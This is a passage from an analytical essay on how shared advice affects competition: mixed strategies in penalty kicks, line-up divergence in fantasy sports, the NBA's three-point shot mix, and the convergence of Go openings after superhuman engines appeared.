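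To avoid this, the offence needs a mixed strategy, which chooses at random with set probabilities. If it plays A with probability p and the defence guards A, the offence succeeds 50p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 40p per cent of the time. If the defence guards B, the offence succeeds 90p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 60p per cent of the time. These are equal when p is 0.6, and the success rate is then 66% whatever the defence does. By the same reasoning, a defence that guards A 60% of the time holds every offence to 66%. These two mixes are the equilibrium, since neither side can do better by changing only its own.

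In equilibrium, A and B succeed equally often, so comparing their success rates no longer helps the offence choose. The offence still has to play them in the right proportions, because if it shifts towards A, the defence can shift towards stopping A.

Equilibrium advice does worse than a simpler strategy against opponents who have not adapted. If defenders still guard A 40% of the time, the 60–40 mix succeeds 66% of the time, while always playing A succeeds 74% of the time. The best advice therefore depends on how many opponents have the advisor. If a share s of them have it and always guard A, while the rest still guard A 40% of the time, always playing A succeeds (74 − 24s)% of the time. This falls below 66% once s exceeds one third. An advisor that recommends a single action can therefore give its first few clients good advice but be wrong for everyone well before the whole field uses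 it.

Identical advice need not produce identical play. Two offences that both follow the 60–40 mix choose the same attack on only 52% of plays (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). This works only if each makes its own random draw. If the advisor makes the draw and gives the same answer to anyone who describes the same situation, the defender can ask it which attack is coming. The same kind of reasoning can apply to a whole league. *On Optimal Offensive Strategies in Basketball* (Kohli, 2015) shows that teams relying on two-point shots and teams relying on three-point shots can coexist stably if each style does better against the other.

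Penalty kicks in football are a close real-life version of this game. The ball reaches the goal so fast that the keeper has to commit at about the moment the kicker strikes it. *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), by the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta, uses data on 1,417 penalties from professional matches. Kickers are better at shooting to one side, which for a right-footed player is his own left. The table gives the percentage of kicks that scored.

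| | Keeper dives to kicker's stronger side | Keeper dives to kicker's weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims at stronger side | 69.9 | 92.9 |
| Kicker aims at weaker side | 95.0 | 58.3 |

If kickers and keepers both played the equilibrium for these numbers, kickers would aim at their stronger side 61.5% of the time and keepers would dive there 58.0% of the time. In practice, kickers aimed there 60.0% of the time and keepers dived there 57.7% of the time. A kicker scores about 80% of the time in equilibrium, but would score 70% if he always chose his stronger side and the keeper knew it.

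Palacios-Huerta also tested 42 individual players, 22 kickers and 20 keepers. In theory, each player should succeed equally often on both sides and choose a side independently of his earlier choices. The data contradicted these predictions for about as many players as chance would produce. This is weaker support for the theory than it sounds, because for a player with 40 kicks, 24 to one side and 16 to the other, the test would usually miss a true difference of ten percentage points in success rates. The close match in the pooled figures is better evidence, although pooling can hide players who err in opposite directions.

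Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Tim Groseclose studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues in *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous* (2002), and counted the middle of the goal as a third option alongside the two sides. Their model predicts that kickers choose the middle more often than keepers stay there. In the data, kickers chose the middle 79 times and keepers stayed there 11 times. Kickers scored on 81% of shots down the middle, 77% to their stronger side and 70% to their weaker side. With samples this small, those gaps could be luck, and Chiappori and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that kickers did equally well with each option.

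In *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (2007), Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues found that keepers stayed in the middle for 6% of 286 penalty kicks, while 29% of the shots went there. They concluded that keepers would save more by staying put more often, and suggested that a keeper feels worse about conceding a goal if he didn't move. If the researchers are right, advice to stay put would help the first keepers who took it, but kickers would soon aim at the corners more.

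Professionals in other sports also seem to mix their choices in the right proportions, but not randomly enough. Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, found that top tennis players won about the same share of points serving to either side, but switched sides too often for the sequence to be random. An opponent with a good memory, or a computer, could exploit that pattern.

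All these players reached their mixes without an optimizing advisor. In *Soccernomics* (2009), Simon Kuper and Stefan Szymanski describe a team that did get advice. Before the 2008 Champions League final, Palacios-Huerta sent Chelsea a report on Manchester United's keeper, Edwin van der Sar, who dived to a kicker's stronger side too often. The match went to penalties. By their account, Chelsea's first six kicks all went to van der Sar's left, where the report would send a right-footed kicker. Before the seventh, van der Sar pointed to that corner. Nicolas Anelka shot to the other side, van der Sar saved it, and Chelsea lost the final.

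One shootout proves very little, and Chelsea's kickers had scored five of those six. But even an accurate report on van der Sar's habits could have become a liability once he had seen several players in a row follow it. Sending two kicks in three to the recommended side would have kept some of the benefit and made the kicks harder for him to predict.

### Choices that lose value when others make them

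In daily fantasy sports, an entrant picks a line-up of real athletes within a spending limit and scores points based on how those athletes perform that day. Entrants can get projections of every athlete's points and software that finds the line-up with the highest projected total. Two people who use the same projections and settings get the same line-up. Large tournaments pay most of the prize money to the top few of thousands of entries, and tied entries split the prizes for the places they occupy.

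The line-up most likely to score highest can be a bad one to enter if everyone else enters it too. Suppose 100 people compete for a single prize of $1,000 and must choose between line-up A and line-up B, and A outscores B 60% of the time. If everyone enters A, they all tie and get $10 each. If one person switches to B, he wins the whole prize whenever B outscores A, so he can expect $400. If n people enter B, each of them can expect 400/n dollars, and each of the others can expect 600/(100 − n). These amounts are equal when n is 40, and everyone can then expect $10.

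The advisor is right that A is the better line-up, and anyone who enters B after 40 others have done so is making a mistake. But telling all 100 people to enter A leaves $400 for the first person who enters B instead. The advisor could tell 60 people to enter A and 40 to enter B, if it knew who was asking, or it could tell everyone to pick A with a probability of 60%. More generally, Ballestero and colleagues point out that competitors who can't communicate can still make different choices if they are different enough to begin with, or if they can randomize reliably. People who all use one advisor have lost some of their natural differences, so they depend more on randomizing, which language models currently do worse than people.

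Real tournaments have an enormous number of possible line-ups, and nobody knows exactly what the crowd will enter. *Picking Winners in Daily Fantasy Sports Using Integer Programming* (2016), by David Hunter, Juan Pablo Vielma and Tauhid Zaman, addresses part of the problem. Tournaments often let one person submit many entries, and the paper gives a method for choosing the set most likely to include a winner. Each line-up needs a high expected score and a high variance, because an ordinary good score wins next to nothing. In ice hockey, picking teammates who play together raises the variance, since a single goal can earn points for the scorer and the players who assisted him. The line-ups also have to overlap as little as possible, so that they don't all fail together. Hunter and his colleagues used this method in hockey contests with thousands of entries and finished in the top ten several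 times.

Their method makes one person's entries differ from each other but does not account for what rivals will pick. Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal added that step in *How to Play Fantasy Sports Strategically (and Win)* (2021). They used past contests to predict what share of entrants would choose each athlete, then looked for line-ups likely to beat that predicted crowd. They tried the approach on contests during the 17-week 2017 NFL season. The money in these tournaments comes from a few rare wins, so one season is too short to establish how much the crowd model added, but the reasoning is sound. The model also works better the more the rest of the field relies on common projections, because a crowd that follows the same advice is easier to predict.

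An episode in 2015 suggests how much entrants value this information. An employee of DraftKings, one of the two largest fantasy companies, published figures too early on which athletes entrants had chosen. He had also won $350,000 that week at its main competitor, FanDuel. An investigation commissioned by DraftKings concluded that he had received the figures too late to use them. Many people were angry anyway, because someone who knows what the crowd has picked can tell which good athletes are underused. Haugh and Singal can use their method to estimate what such inside information is worth.

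Advice to be different can also lose its value if too many entrants follow it. If every entrant's software lowers its rating of the most popular athlete, few people will pick him and he becomes a good choice. In the example, B is better than A only until 40 people have entered B. The benefit of being different depends on how the contest pays. Fantasy sites run "double-up" contests, in which somewhat less than half of the entrants each win about twice their fee. The athletes and projections are the same, but an entrant only has to beat a middling score, so an unusual line-up helps much less.

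The contestants gain nothing as a group by diverging, because the prize is $1,000 however they divide themselves. In other divergence games, diverging does change the total. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two firms that use AI agents to screen the same pool of applicants, half of them highly productive. Together the firms have places for half the pool. Each agent can study the applicants' CVs or their letters, which are equally informative but contain different errors. If both agents study the same documents, 69% of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 73% if one studies the CVs and the other the letters.

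## Has basketball's move to the three-point shot gone too far?

Basketball's move to the three-point shot began by correcting a plain mistake, much as football teams did when they started going for it more often on fourth down. NBA teams were taking many long twos that would have been threes from a step or two further back. Defenders now guard the line more closely, so the right number of threes also depends on how opponents defend. Each team has its own analysts, but they have given much the same advice for well over a decade, which makes this the best-documented case of a league acting on one recommendation.

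The advice rests on a break-even calculation. A team that makes 33.3% of its threes averages one point per shot, the same as a team that makes 50% of its twos. Kirk Goldsberry, an analyst who began mapping NBA shots in the early 2010s, explained in WBUR's *Steph Curry, 'Moreyball' and the NBA's 3-point revolution* that players make 30–40% of their shots from almost any distance beyond about four feet. That is around the break-even rate for a three but well below the 50% needed for a long two.

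Coaches started favouring the three-point shot before analysts did. Mike D'Antoni told the same programme that his Phoenix Suns couldn't match Shaquille O'Neal, the dominant centre of the early 2000s, so he sped up the game and spread shooters around the arc. In 2004–05 the Suns went from fewer than 15 three-point attempts a game to 24.7, the most in the league, and won 62 games. He later coached Houston under general manager Daryl Morey, the sport's best-known advocate of analytics. D'Antoni said that having numbers to show his players gave him the confidence to go up to 40 or 50 attempts.

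The rest of the league followed. The table's figures for 2004–05 and 2017–18 are league totals from Bonilla (2019), *Yearly League Totals and Per 100 Possessions Data Added to Basketball-Reference*. Those for 2014–15 and 2024–25 come from WBUR, those for 2021–22 and 2022–23 from Stein's *Free throw shooting (still) never better*, and those for 2025–26 from the statistics site StatMuse.

| Season | Threes per team per game |
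|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 15.8 |
| 2014–15 | 22.4 |
| 2017–18 | 29.0 |
| 2021–22 | 35.2 |
| 2022–23 (part of the season) | 34.2 |
| 2024–25 | 37.6 |
| 2025–26 | 37.0 |

The small fall in 2025–26 could mean that the rise is over, but the number also fell in 2022–23 and then went up again.

Most of the extra threes replaced long twos, and that part of the change was surely right. According to Paine's *NBA Teams Might Genuinely Be Taking Too Many 3-Pointers Now*, shots between ten feet and the three-point line fell from 39% of all attempts in 1999–2000 to 14% in 2024–25, while shots within three feet of the basket fell only slightly.

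The 50% benchmark for twos is out of date, though. In 2025–26 teams made 55.0% of their twos, so they needed to make 36.7% of their threes to score as much per shot, and they made 36.0%. Before counting free throws, the average two was worth 1.10 points and the average three 1.08.

### Why averages mislead

The right mix of twos and threes depends on the marginal return of each, which is the gain from one more attempt, rather than on the average return. A team that shoots threes until the two averages are equal may therefore not have the right mix.

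Suppose threes make up a share x of a team's shots. The team takes its most open threes first, so the more it shoots, the worse they get, and the average three is worth 1.3 − 0.5x points. Defenders who have to guard the arc leave more room near the basket, an effect called spacing, so the average two is worth 0.9 + 0.3x points. The average shot is then worth x(1.3 − 0.5x) + (1 − x)(0.9 + 0.3x), or 0.9 + 0.7x − 0.8x².

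| Share of threes | Average three | Average two | Average shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.125 | 1.005 | 1.047 |
| 43.75% | 1.081 | 1.031 | 1.053 |
| 50% | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.050 |

The best mix is 43.75% threes, but threes average more points than twos until they make up 50% of shots. At 43.75%, a three is still worth 0.05 points more than a two on average, so an analyst comparing the averages recommends more threes, and the team gets worse if it follows that advice.

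For example, if a team that takes 50 threes and 50 twos replaces one two with a three, the switch itself gains nothing, because both kinds of shot average the same number of points. The other 50 threes each lose 0.005 points, or 0.25 in all, because the team is now taking worse ones. The twos each gain about 0.003 points from the extra spacing, or 0.15 in all. The team ends up 0.10 points worse off.

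The loss is small, however. Going all the way to 50% threes lowers scoring by 0.003 points per shot, or about 0.3 points a game at the 89 shots a team now takes. The curve is almost flat near the best mix, so a team can go well past it and hardly notice.

The averages can also mislead in the other direction. If spacing is twice as strong, the average two is worth 0.9 + 0.6x and the average shot is worth 0.9 + x − 1.1x². The average shot is worth the most when 45.5% of shots are threes, but the average two and the average three are already equal at 36.4%. At the best mix, twos are worth 0.10 points more than threes, and an analyst who relied on that gap would wrongly tell the team to shoot fewer threes.

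### The evidence that teams have overshot

Paine compares two-point and three-point shots on more than points per attempt, and fouls are the most important addition. In the 2024–25 season, teams got about 16.4 free throws a game from two-point attempts and 1.1 from threes. True shooting percentage, which counts free throws as well as baskets, was 58.4% for twos and 54.3% for threes, and the gap had been growing for more than five years.

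He then looked at rebounds and at what the opponent does next. Rebounds make little difference. Defences recovered 76% of missed threes and 68% of missed twos, but players miss threes more often, so at the shooting percentages above the offence gets the ball back after about 15% of all threes and 14% of all twos. Opponents also score more easily after a missed two than after a missed three. When Paine combined all this into a net figure for each kind of shot, twos were at their highest since at least 2000–01 and threes were well below their level a decade earlier.

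His calculation starts once a team has taken a shot, so it leaves out turnovers. One of his readers suggested that a team is more likely to lose the ball while trying to get a two than a three. That is plausible, since getting close to the basket usually means dribbling or passing through defenders. If so, counting turnovers would reduce the advantage of twos by an unknown amount.

Justin Ehrlich and Shane Sanders, professors of sports analytics at Syracuse University, told WBUR that an average three is worth 1.09 points and an average two 1.17, including free throws. They found that threes were the better shot until about 2018–19. Their figures add little independent support to Paine's, because doubling his true shooting percentages to get points per attempt gives the same 1.09 and 1.17.

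On the same programme, Goldsberry disagreed with their conclusion, calling the gap an artifact of the disappearance of midrange shots. Suppose a team takes 30 layups worth 1.3 points each and 30 long twos worth 0.8 each. Its average two is worth 1.05. If it replaces 20 of the long twos with threes, its average two rises to 1.175, although nobody has become better at making twos. The team can't get 1.175 points from each two it adds back, because the ones it gave up were worth 0.8. Paine similarly argues that cutting back on threes would probably mean bringing back some of the bad twos.

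Both sides can be right about different shots. A team gains by replacing a three with a layup but usually loses by replacing it with an 18-foot jump shot. Every team already wants layups, and defences try hardest to prevent them.

### A model of the whole possession

The most elaborate attempt at an answer is a July 2026 paper by Nirek Duma and Leo Benaharon, *Efficient Frontier Optimization of NBA Shot Selection Using Markov Reward Processes*. They treat a possession as a chain of situations, such as a missed corner three, an offensive rebound or a trip to the free-throw line, and use records of every play from the 2021–22 to 2025–26 seasons to estimate how often each situation leads to each of the others. They then assign points to made shots and free throws to calculate how many points a team can expect to score before it loses the ball.

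This counts the value of second chances. Offences recovered 39% of their misses at the rim, 27% of midrange misses and 26% of missed threes. Duma and Benaharon then varied the mix of shots and recalculated the expected points. They subtracted one penalty for how much a mix's returns vary from game to game and another for how much a team's scoring pattern tends to change after a timeout, when the defence can adjust. They chose from the mixes with the best trade-off between points and risk, picking the one beyond which extra risk added very few expected points.

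| | Actual share of shots | Recommended share |
|---|---|---|
| At the rim | 34.0% | 43.1% |
| Midrange | 25.5% | 21.6% |
| Corner threes | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Other threes | 30.1% | 25.8% |

Duma and Benaharon conclude that the league has gone slightly past the best mix of twos and threes. At the best mix, threes would fall from 40.4% of shots to 35.3%.

The model assumes that players' shooting percentage from each area stays the same however often they shoot from there. Under its recommendation, teams would take about a quarter more shots at the rim with no fall in accuracy, which presumably means defenders would not adjust. This amounts to setting both slopes in the worked example to zero, although those slopes determine the best mix. Duma and Benaharon acknowledge this, and held the percentages constant because a simple regression of accuracy on attempts would be worse. A team may shoot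 more threes on a given night because it is making them, or because the defence is leaving its shooters open.

On a common scale, Duma and Benaharon's settings weight the variance penalty several times as heavily as expected points. An unpredictable score hurts the stronger team in a game but helps the weaker one, so an average team facing an average opponent has no reason to avoid it. Threes also affect variance less than people tend to think. At 2025–26 shooting percentages, and if each shot is independent, cutting threes from 41.5% of shots to 35.3% would lower the standard deviation of a team's points from the field only from about 11.3 to 11.1. Taking six fewer threes a game would do little to prevent nights like the Houston Rockets' 27 straight missed threes in a 2018 playoff game.

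Duma and Benaharon also cite an earlier forecast by Fichman and O'Brien, who applied investment portfolio theory to shot selection and predicted that threes would settle at about 38% of attempts. The league passed that figure in 2019 and was at 41.5% in 2025–26. Teams may have overshot, or the forecast may have been too low. Fichman and O'Brien did not count offensive rebounds, and any estimate of the best mix becomes outdated as players get better at shooting from long range.

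### What would settle it

Nobody has good estimates of the two slopes, and the league's history doesn't provide them. *Expected Points Above Average* (2024) finds that threes from beyond the arc's main curve began to replace midrange shots in 2012–13, while league-wide percentages in each area of the court stayed fairly steady. But players became better shooters over the same years, and even some centres now shoot well from distance. Goldsberry also notes that players increasingly shoot from 27 or 28 feet, well behind the line. Better shooters taking harder shots can produce a steady percentage, so the league's record doesn't show that extra threes leave accuracy unchanged. If players' improvement did offset the harder shots, a team that added more threes tomorrow with the same players would see its percentage fall.

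The same difficulty applies to spacing. Twos have become much more valuable as threes have increased. Better spacing would cause this, but so would dropping the worst twos. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to know how much easier a given layup becomes when, say, a fourth shooter replaces a player whom defenders ignore. Tracking data on where all ten players stand could help, and Duma and Benaharon call for it.

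The best indirect evidence is that shooting efficiency has stopped rising. According to the statistics site databallr, the league's true shooting percentage rose from 51.4% in 2001 to a peak of 58.1% in 2023. The average team was also at 58.1% in 2025–26, although it took almost three more threes a game than in 2022–23. Better defence could explain some of that, but it is also roughly what one would expect if the league were near the flat top of the curve, where taking slightly too many threes is hard to distinguish from taking slightly too few. The averages that Paine, Ehrlich and Sanders report can't settle the question either, because their gap of 0.08 points in favour of twos is slightly smaller than the gap at the best mix in the example with strong spacing.

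If teams now take too many threes, they are probably losing a fraction of a point per game. Since every team makes the same mistake, it doesn't change the average team's number of wins. A team that corrected it alone would gain very little, so slow correction doesn't mean that analysts have stopped paying attention.

### Whether all teams play alike

Teams still differ a good deal in the share of their shots that are threes, the measure people complain about most. But Adam Silver, the NBA's commissioner, has complained of "a certain homogeneity in the game", with teams copying each other's styles. D'Antoni calls it a copycat league because, he says, some coaches have no original ideas.

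In 2025–26 the Golden State Warriors took the most threes, 44.1 a game, or 49.7% of their shots. The Sacramento Kings took the fewest, according to StatMuse, at 30.2 a game, or 33.9%. The gap of 14 attempts is nearly as large as the rise in the league average since 2014–15. The Kings still took more threes than the average team did in 2017–18.

The evidence is mixed on whether teams have moved closer together in the share of their shots that are threes. The highest share has fallen. The Boston Celtics took more threes than twos in 2024–25, but no team did in 2025–26, when Boston's share was 46.7%. The teams with the lowest shares, however, have spread out. In Basketball-Reference's *2022-23 NBA Season Summary*, the ten lowest shares ranged from 33.1% to 36.1%, a spread of 3 percentage points. In 2025–26, the ten lowest covered more than 6 points. The standard deviation across all thirty teams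 that season was 4.2 points, so a typical team was about four points from the league average of 41.5%.

Goldsberry reports in The Ringer's *The NBA Has Entered a Golden Age of Buckets* that even the Celtics, who had gone further than any other team in favouring threes, took 15.8 two-point jump shots a game early in 2025–26, up from 9.5 the season before. He attributes most of this to Jaylen Brown taking a larger share of the offence, so the increase may have more to do with who was playing than with a change of mind about which shots score more on average.

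The share of threes also doesn't show how differently teams get their shots. The same article describes three teams that were shooting at record efficiency early that season. The Denver Nuggets scored well from everywhere, the Los Angeles Lakers scored mostly near the basket, and the Milwaukee Bucks scored through shooters set up by their star forward, Giannis Antetokounmpo, who drew defenders towards him. Over the full season, the three teams with the highest true shooting percentages were Denver, the Lakers and the Los Angeles Clippers. All three took a slightly smaller share of their shots from three than average.

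Teams have also won with far fewer threes than that. In 2022–23, Denver had the tenth-lowest three-point share in the league and won 53 games and the championship. In 2025–26, the Detroit Pistons took the second-fewest threes and won about 60 games (Dubin 2026, *Some early-season trends*). The Houston Rockets, who under Morey and D'Antoni had relied on threes more than any other team, took the third-fewest and led the league with 15 offensive rebounds a game. Sports Illustrated's *The Four Stats That Will Define the 2026–27 NBA Season* (2026) describes offensive rebounding as a revived tactic. Most teams gave it up during the three-point boom because players behind the arc are badly placed to rebound, and trying would leave their team open to a fast counterattack. The league average was around 10 offensive rebounds a game for a decade and rose to 11.4 in 2025–26.

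Teams that take few threes are not generally better. The Kings took even fewer than Detroit and were outscored by 10 points per 100 possessions. Sports Info Solutions' *Winning The Old-Fashioned Way* reports that over one stretch of games six of the ten teams with the most wins were in the bottom ten for threes, but such lists depend heavily on the dates. Two of those six, Denver and the Miami Heat, were not in the bottom ten over the whole of 2025–26.

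The start of the 2026–27 season doesn't suggest that the league is moving in one direction. The Orlando Magic, who took few threes the year before and made only 34.3% of them, opened the season by taking more, according to Orlando Magic Daily's *Orlando Magic are embracing the change needed to fix their 3-point shooting* (2026). The Portland Trail Blazers made the same 34.3% on far more attempts, and Rip City Project's *Timberwolves loss was more proof the Blazers settle for too many threes* (2026) argues that they should take fewer. Early results in Boston suggested that the team had swapped threes for free throws, but Keith Smith (2026), in *Free Post Friday*, dismissed the change as not real. Dubin notes that the Philadelphia 76ers' strong early defence rested partly on keeping opponents from taking threes.

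Portland and Denver show why the same advice suits some teams better than others. In 2025–26 Portland took 42.2 threes a game and made 14.5, while Denver took 35.8 and made 14.2. Based on these averages, Portland should have shot fewer threes and Denver more. But Denver's players may have made 39.6% of their threes because they only took good shots.

### Whether good shots still win games

If every team knows which shots are best, choosing them should no longer separate winners from losers. Some of the evidence fits this. Across the thirty teams in 2025–26, the correlation between the share of shots that were threes and true shooting percentage was only about 0.17, so shot mix explains around 3% of the differences in efficiency. Golden State, with the most threes, had the 18th-best offence. FanSided's *Defining teams by their offensive style* (2019) identified five teams in the better half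 of the league on all four of its measures of style, including shot selection, but three of them scored less efficiently than average. It attributes this to talent and to how well a style suits a team's players.

Shot selection can still matter even when it correlates only weakly with teams' records. If all thirty teams chose equally good shots, shot selection would explain none of the difference in their records, but a team that went back to the long twos of 2000 would still lose a lot of games. Teams also choose their mix of shots to suit their players, so the correlation can't show what would happen if a given team changed its mix.

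The share of shots that are threes is also a crude measure of shot quality, which depends on who is shooting and how closely he is guarded. The Milwaukee Bucks' 2025–26 season was a small test of the better measure. About a quarter of the way through it, they had made 41% of their 795 threes. Goldsberry warned that this was probably unsustainable, because on threes taken straight from a pass they ranked first in the league in accuracy but 27th in shot quality. They made about 38% of their threes over the rest of the season, still above the league average of 36%. Some of their early success was luck, as their shot quality had suggested, and some was the skill of their shooters.

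## Do players who train with the same engine play alike?

NBA teams took up the three-point shot after separately analysing much the same data. Go and chess players have far more in common than those teams did, because almost every strong player consults the same few superhuman programs, which anyone can download. They also have less reason to vary their play. Both players see the whole board, so a good move stays good even if the opponent expects it, and neither has to choose at random as a penalty taker does. If a shared public tool makes competitors alike in any field, it should do so in Go and chess.

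Training with the same engines has made professional Go players play more alike in the opening, where they repeat a few sequences much more often than they did before 2017. The evidence is weaker for later parts of the game, and some of the narrowing in openings began before the engines were strong enough for professionals to learn from them.

### How players train with an engine

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes how Go professionals used to learn by reviewing top players' tournament moves and discussing them with each other. They had no numerical estimate of how good a move was, which an engine provides. According to Choi and colleagues, a modern Go program suggests three to five moves for any position, each with an estimated chance of winning, and shows the five to ten moves likely to follow. The player can also try a different move and see the program's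 reply.

Much of the training is reviewing one's own games. In an interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, says that a move that cuts the chance of winning from 60% to 40% is an error, and one that cuts it from 80% to 20% is a critical mistake. He says the old discussions after a game are now "almost meaningless". He also uses a program to predict opponents' early moves, and those opponents have probably consulted the same program.

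Professionals play from memory, which helps most at the start because every game begins from the same empty board. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, found that by the 21st move, 99% of professional games had reached a sequence of moves not found in any earlier recorded game. From then on, players can't rely on repeating a memorized line and have to judge the position.

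### How to measure whether players are alike

The simplest measure is the share of a player's moves that match the engine's first choice. A high share doesn't prove copying, because many moves are obvious to any strong player. In Shin and colleagues' records from 1950 to 2021, about 40% of moves matched the first choice of the program KataGo, and players made most of those moves before the program existed. Two players can also match the engine equally often and still differ from each other on all the other moves.

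Other measures compare the players with each other. Suppose a field plays 100 games a year and has five openings to choose from. Opening E, which the engine recommends, is new in the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with openings A, B, C, D | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 0 |
| Games with opening E | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Concentration index | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
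| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Effective number of openings | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Divergence from the year before | – | 0.52 | 0 |

The concentration index (the Herfindahl–Hirschman index in economics) is the sum of the squared shares of the openings. In year 1 it is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, which is roughly the chance that two games picked at random have the same opening. The Gini coefficient is zero if all openings are equally popular and close to one if a single opening out of many is played in every game. Researchers often measure diversity as one minus the Gini coefficient.

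Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all openings, where p is an opening's share of games. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of openings, which is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally popular openings that would have the same entropy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the mix of openings differs between two years. It is the entropy of the two years' average mix minus the average of their entropies, scaled in the table so that 0 means the same mix and 1 means no openings in common.

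Year 2 has the most novelty, with 70 games using an opening that nobody played the year before, yet variety falls that year. In year 3 the divergence drops to zero, although play is just as concentrated. A low divergence means the mix of openings has stopped changing, not that it has returned to the old one. Studies of the same players can seem to contradict each other because they use different measures.

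### Fewer corner sequences in Go

Go players usually start in the corners of the board, where they have many standard sequences, called joseki, to choose from. A good joseki leaves both sides with about the same chance of winning, so neither has a reason to avoid it. For *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in the first corner that the players contested. They compared the years before and after the first superhuman program became public in February 2017.

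For about fifteen years before that, the four most common sequences made up between 8% and 13% of the total. Soon afterwards, the top four made up as much as 37%. The concentration index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, so the chance that two games share a corner sequence went from roughly 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. The most popular sequence of the new era grew from almost nothing to 18.7%. That share squared is 0.035, so this sequence probably accounts for most of the rise in the index.

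Professionals dropped the old favourites because the program rated them as worse for one side. It rates the new sequences as more evenly balanced. The field gained knowledge and lost some variety, but about 19 in every 20 pairs of games still have different sequences.

The strongest players converged the most. The ten sequences most common in 2021 made up 66.8% of those begun by players in the top tenth of the rankings and 52.6% of those begun by the bottom tenth. In 2003 these figures were about 4% and 2.5%. Choi and colleagues think that top players understand the engine's suggestions better, since the program gives a number but no explanation. But top players also train together more. South Korea's national team, for example, used the program Leela Zero. A corner sequence takes two players to complete, so if the best players mostly play each other, they will repeat more of what they have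 all studied.

The study has no comparison group of professionals who never had access to the programs. The timing is still persuasive, because concentration was flat for fifteen years and then tripled almost at once. The internet and earlier Go software had produced no similar rise during that period. The result also held when Choi and colleagues used ten moves instead of eight.

The earlier study by Choi and colleagues adds some evidence that players moved towards the engine's first choice in particular, not just towards good moves. Younger professionals, who probably used the programs more, increased how often they matched the engine's first choice by 3.1 percentage points more than older ones did. The extra increase was 2.5 points for matching any of its top three moves and 1.8 for any of its top five. Over a third of the 3.1 points must therefore have come from players switching to the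 first choice from another move in the top five. Such switches reduce variety and may improve the quality of play very little.

### Better moves and newer ones

Shin and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about variety. They had KataGo assess 5.8 million professional decisions from the first sixty moves of each game. To score each decision, they calculated how many percentage points lower the chance of winning was after the player's move than after the engine's best move, and subtracted that from 100. If the best move wins 55% of the time and the player's move wins 52%, the quality score is 97. Quality hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply.

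Their novelty measure is the move at which a game first departs from every earlier game on record, so a game that departs at move 10 is more novel than one that departs at move 15. This move tends to come later as records accumulate, since there are more games to repeat, but after 2016 it came earlier.

New moves also became much less risky. Before the programs, the first move that departed from all earlier recorded games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was 0.09 points worse. Other moves improved by about 0.60 points, so new moves improved by about 1.11 in total.

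These numbers give little direct support to the idea, suggested by the paper's title, that AI improved play by increasing novelty. Only one of the sixty moves KataGo assessed in each game is novel, so its extra improvement of about half a point contributes less than 0.01 points to the average improvement of about 0.60 points per move. Novelty could matter more if a new idea also led to better moves afterwards, and Shin and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

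The researchers tested whether players were merely reciting the engine's moves. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, among moves 21 to 50, which players could hardly have memorized, and among replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's line. They also added 600,000 moves from games the engine played against itself to the record, and treated them as if they had been played just before the first superhuman programs appeared. Novelty still rose, so the new moves were not just copies of those games.

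The tests are good evidence that players were not just reciting memorized moves, but they do not rule out a lot of copying. They count a player who learned the engine's second choice as having differed from it, and the engine's games against itself may not include the positions that professionals studied. Players probably both memorized openings and got better at judging positions.

The rise in novelty is compatible with the fall in variety that Choi and colleagues found. When a whole field adopts the same new opening, its games differ from earlier recorded games early on, as in year 2 of the example. The two studies also differ in scope, since one followed the whole board from the first move and the other followed a single corner. Two games can have the same corner sequence but differ elsewhere, so each can still be new as a whole.

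### Later in the game

Gao (2022), in *PGD*, ran KataGo on 98,043 professional games from 1950 to 2021 and found that after 2016 the share of moves matching KataGo's choices rose steeply in the first fifty moves and far less in the rest of the game. Gao attributes the difference to the later game being harder to imitate.

The quality gains were also largest early on. In Choi and colleagues' data, the first public program reduced the average loss per move over the first thirty moves by about 0.76 points, from 2.47. Younger players gained more than older ones, by 0.203 points a move over the first thirty moves but only 0.050 over the first 180, which implies an extra gain of only about 0.02 points a move from move 31 to move 180. In the corner study, players also spent less time on the standard sequences and more on the later stages.

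Players have therefore standardized the moves they can prepare at home. This leaves them more time on the clock for the moves they have to work out at the board, where training with the same engine has made their play less alike than their similar openings would suggest.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (October 2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured how complicated whole games are. They treated each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas, used KataGo to estimate how much an extra stone would change who controls each group or area, and linked those that changed together. Their "tension" score, the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix, is high when one move can affect several parts of the board. They added up the scores over the first 200 moves, using about 150 professional games from each four-year period between 1980 and 2026.

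Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began rising in 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high since. Professionals after 2016 are close to the program Leela Zero on this measure. Among amateurs, tension falls as players improve, because beginners create a mess of local fights. The rise among professionals is therefore probably not just a side effect of higher skill. The rise fits the idea that professionals learned from the programs to leave more of the board unsettled.

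However, every professional could play more complicated games than in 1990 while the games differed from each other as much as they did then. A rise in complexity alone is a shift shared by the whole field, like the football leagues' move to shorter passes, and not convergence.

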